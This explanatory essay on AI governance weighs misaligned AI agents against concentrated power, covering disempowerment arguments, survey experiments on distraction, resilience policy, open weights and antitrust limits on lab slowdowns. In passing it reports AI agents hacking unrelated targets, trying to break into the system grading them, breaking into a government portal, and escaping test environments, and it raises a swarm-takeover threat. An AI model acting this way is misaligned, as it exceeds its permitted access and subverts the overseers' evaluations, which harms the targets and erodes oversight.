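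Present harms can legitimately be connected with catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse by damaging society and politics, without any misaligned superhuman system. For example, if false information from AI made two nuclear powers less able to trust each other's statements, a crisis between them would be more dangerous, even though the AI would still not be a dangerous agent.

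### Changing the subject without noticing

Jan Kulveit noticed something similar while discussing gradual disempowerment for a year and a half. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he describes thoughtful people who take other existential risks from AI seriously but keep shifting their attention away from this one.

Besides the shell game, in which people count on another part of society to solve the problem, Kulveit describes "the flinch". For example, a researcher agrees that AI could make people less important to the economy, then wants to discuss whether machines will ever give better massages than humans. Others treat the argument as a version of one they already know. Alignment researchers often tell him that aligned AI will solve the problem later, or that everyone is doomed anyway. He replies that a powerful company or government will probably have built that AI,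 so we have to ask whose wishes it will serve. By then, weaker AI may already have made people less important to those institutions.

Kulveit also suspects that careers and funding play a part. AI companies began with worries about power and technical failure, and he thinks it is not in their interest for their researchers to look too closely at a danger that remains even when the technology works. His example is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is detailed about biology but, Kulveit says, vague about what happens once the human economy is obsolete.

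Explaining why people avoid an argument does not show that the argument is right. Several commenters gave Kulveit a simpler explanation, that busy people quickly dismiss new grand theories about AI because most of them are bad. One commenter stopped reading after the summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. This commenter disagreed with it, expecting power to be more concentrated and progress to be faster. Kulveit ends by saying he doesn't know what is really going on.

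When someone seems to be avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion, asking which premise they reject is more productive than guessing at their motives, and it lets someone with a real objection state it. Another commenter suggested working through the details together. If someone says that the state will handle it, both sides can try to describe what the state would look like in five years. This makes it harder to keep switching between assumptions, because the same officials can't both lose influence and be the ones who restore it.

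### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics say that people who talk about extinction are changing the subject. In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits one version of the complaint into two claims, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that these draw attention away from real harms. Both claims are uncertain. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't have to mean less attention to harm. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

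Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

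In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

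Headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

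One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. However, participants in the third experiment rated all the statements, while those in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, so the third was not an exact repeat.

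So reading about extinction probably doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least during a survey. Months of such news might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi also list bias, misinformation and job losses among the immediate harms people worried about most, and reading about extinction might affect worry about concentrated power differently.

Their experiments can't show what happens in institutions, where attention is scarcer. A voter can worry about both extinction and unfair benefits decisions, but a parliamentary committee that spends seven of its ten hearing days on extinction has three left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open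 question. Nature's editors could therefore still be right about governments, though a danger that gets too much attention may still be real.

### When changing the subject is fair

It is often reasonable to answer a question about rogue AI by talking about the companies that own AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do this openly when they say which dangers they think matter more. A committee chair with one afternoon left may decide to spend it on police surveillance because nobody will settle the question of superintelligence in that time. She can make that decision without any opinion on whether AI will rebel.

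Changing the subject is also fair when one danger affects the other. If obedient AI would make a coup easier, someone who argues that AI will be obedient should also bring up coups.

In all these cases, the speaker admits the subject has changed and gives a new reason for the new claim. Suppose an official asks whether an AI agent could escape from its test environment, and the developer replies that the real danger is Chinese censorship. The developer may be right about censorship, but the official still needs an answer about the test environment.

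## Choosing policy when the two dangers call for different measures

A remedy for one of these dangers often makes the other worse. An official worried about dangerous agents may want a law that lets only five licensed companies train the most capable models, because inspectors can watch five companies more easily than five hundred. But that law would be a very bad way to prevent concentrated power, since it would protect those five companies from new competitors.

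Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension inescapable in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They write that defending against a superintelligence would require central control over AI, while defending against people who use AI for their own ends often means making it more widely available.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of settling such conflicts, which is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its cost. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a licensing law would cost $10 billion and might prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If the law lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred, it is worth $1 trillion. If it lowers it by one in a million, it is worth $100 million, a hundredth of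 its cost. They prefer robust policies, which still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

### Four groups of resilience measures

Their general strategy is resilience: acting before anything goes wrong so that society can limit the damage when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets
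- building the capacity to govern AI, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and technical experts in government
- preparing for specific harms, with early warning systems, incident reporting, better defenses and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers
- spreading AI and the authority over it, through competition, open models, wide access to AI for defense and several regulators instead of one

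They expect everything in the first three groups to help whichever danger is real. Whistleblower protection, for example, would cover an engineer who discovers that her company's agents keep escaping from their test environment, and also one who discovers that the company has secretly trained a military robot to obey its chief executive. Incident reporting would also help in both cases. Australian officials waited months to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and they would want prompt notice whether the agent had acted on its own or a person had sent it.

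Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies, which is a slight overstatement. Technical experts can help a government supervise AI companies but also watch its citizens. Paying hospitals to defend themselves with AI may make them more dependent on the few companies that sell it. These risks are reasons to design the measures carefully, but they are much weaker than the objections to spreading AI itself.

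Competition and open models help against concentrated power, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend pursuing such measures cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

### Limiting who may hold powerful AI

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licenses and bans on open-weight models. They call this approach nonproliferation.

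They doubt that governments could enforce such limits. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training them. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, and inspectors would have to monitor more and more data centers as that cost fell.

Partial success could also leave society brittle. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights leak, a country that relied on keeping them secret may have neglected its other defenses. Only the few companies that hold the best models would have the access needed for safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop harm closer to where it happens. For example, restricting dangerous biological materials works against a terrorist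 whether she got her instructions from a chatbot or a library.

Their argument about enforcement is weaker for the most advanced models. They write that even the high cost of training is insignificant for states and well-funded organizations, but very few organizations can match the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest companies are spending in 2026. A government could watch a group that small for a while, but it may not stay small for long. An open Chinese model took only five months to roughly match a restricted American one at hacking.

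People who fear losing control of AI can reply that resilience takes time to build and that little time is left. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons to think so. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Second, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they hacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

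This reply challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that organizations will catch a badly behaved system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. The Hugging Face attack was arguably an early warning, since it did little economic damage. But a warning helps only if developers can fix the problem before much more capable systems arrive.

The number of developers matters too. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 5% with five developers and 63% with a hundred. These figures are invented. Narayanan and Kapoor could also object that good defenses might keep a loss of control from becoming a catastrophe, and that five protected companies might be more careless than companies that face competition and outside scrutiny.

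In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes this comparison and points out how much money Amodei has at stake in the rules he wants. His financial interest is a good reason to examine those rules closely.

Some of the measures Amodei wants wouldn't limit the number of developers. The first step in his September plan is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. They could check for dangerous agents without closing the market to anyone, and they might also notice if a company was training its models to secretly serve its owners. However, Amodei does support export controls to limit China's access to powerful AI.

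### Releasing a model's weights

LeCun argued in a July 2025 conversation that open models prevent a few companies from controlling information, and that they are also safer because more people examine them (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025).

LeCun still expects only two or three dominant foundation models, one or two of them open. He compares this to operating systems, where much of the world's computing infrastructure runs on the open system Linux. He argues that if a dominant model is open, a newspaper, a university or a small country can adapt it without asking permission.

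The main argument against release is that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The developer of a closed model can correct a dangerous flaw, monitor customers or cut off access. After thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it.

But the fact that open models can't be recalled also makes them useful against concentrated power. A government that could switch off every dangerous copy could also switch off its opponents' copies. A foreign company running a downloaded model on its own computers would have had much less to fear from the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models.

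A developer can withhold a model and release it later, but can't take it back after releasing it. This favors waiting when the danger is unclear. However, waiting can also have lasting effects if customers build their businesses around closed models in the meantime.

A regulator could make the decision easier by looking at marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. If an equally capable open model is available, releasing another adds little danger, although it may give users a useful alternative. The case for withholding a model is much stronger when it is well ahead of every open one.

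Releasing a model's weights also doesn't change who has the computing power to run it. Suppose a university with 100 chips and a cloud company with 100,000 download the same model, and each copy needs ten chips. The university can run 10 copies and the company 10,000. Ten copies may be enough to check whether another company's assistant slants the news, but they can't compete with 10,000 when AI is doing the work of employees or hackers. Open release therefore does more to prevent control of information than control of markets or the state.

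As a partial answer, LeCun proposes that countries train foundation models together, each contributing computing power while keeping its own data. This would help countries that can't afford to train a leading model alone, but they would still need chips to run it.

### Agreements between laboratories to slow down

AI companies could also reduce the danger by agreeing to develop AI more slowly. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their situation to a game in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each participant gains by defecting. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

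Amodei called for industry-wide coordination on September 12. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver" so that companies could have certain safety discussions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the work could begin without an antitrust exemption.

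Six days later, four people who pay for these companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead attorney also sees a danger in AI, saying it "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that no court had certified the case as a class action as of October 3.

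The legal problem existed before the lawsuit. In June, Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn some kinds of agreement outright, including those to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one of those. Safety may not be an acceptable defense. The Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public.

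Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already described four ways developers could pause in *Coordinated Pausing*. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to do so, submit to a shared auditor, or be required to pause by law. Felstead sees little legal risk in the voluntary version, but a company that pauses alone achieves little. Verification and penalties would make an agreement more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the legal risk, because companies that obey it aren't conspiring.

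For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November whether safety agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from government agencies would be enough. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation in advance, saying the major developers had shown that their incentives don't keep AI safe. The Chamber, a business lobby, published neither names nor a count, so its summary is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many experts hold each view.

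Others suspect the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

A slowdown by the leaders could just as easily help their competitors. If a company is five months ahead and delays its work by six weeks, a rival that keeps going cuts the lead to about three and a half months. The agreement would be more worrying if its members could decide who else may develop AI, or if they stopped selling new models but kept using them internally. The public would then fall further behind the people inside the companies, whose exclusive access could help them seize a state.

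On November 30 both companies' leaders published new proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing progress at the frontier. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

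Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says competition helps prevent concentrated power. The limits would evolve, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

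Legislation along Amodei's lines would avoid much of the antitrust problem and give people outside the companies a say in the terms. Unless it applied only to the most capable models, it could still favor large companies, because small ones might not be able to afford the audits. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Congress may be more receptive after Democrats take control in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may resist.

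### A procedure for choosing

The official can begin by listing specific measures, because a heading like "AI safety" covers both whistleblower protection and a licensing law. For each measure, she separately notes its effect on dangerous agents and on concentrated power, even if she doubts one of these dangers. She then asks what would happen if she adopted the measure and turned out to be wrong about AI.

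| Measure | Dangerous agents | Concentrated power | If her view of AI is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower protection and incident reporting | Helps | Helps | Little harm |
| Embedded evaluators required by law | Helps | Helps if they can report what they find | Some cost to companies |
| Licenses for a few developers | Helps if enforceable | Makes it worse | Protected companies may resist repeal |
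| Open release of a model ahead of all other open ones | May make it worse | Helps, mainly with control of information | Nobody can recall the model |
| Private agreement to slow down | Helps if companies keep to it | Depends on the terms | Companies can end it, but may have learned to collude |
| Slowdown required by law | Helps if enforceable | Depends on whom the law covers | Legislators can repeal it, but benefits arrive later |

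An official who shares LeCun's doubts about dangerous agents might rank open release first, while one who shares Amodei's fears might rank a legally required slowdown first. If both take seriously that they could be wrong, they will instead put whistleblower protection, incident reporting and embedded evaluators first. They can pass those measures together without agreeing on whether AI will rebel.

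Those measures may not be enough. If Amodei is right about what a swarm of agents could soon do, an incident report might arrive after the damage. The official can use robustness to decide what to do first but not when to stop, and she may eventually have to accept a measure that makes one danger worse. She can limit the harm from a mistake by choosing reversible measures and deciding in advance what evidence would change her mind. A licensing law could expire after two years unless legislators renewed it, and a developer could hold back its best model's weights until outside researchers had tested what people could do with them.
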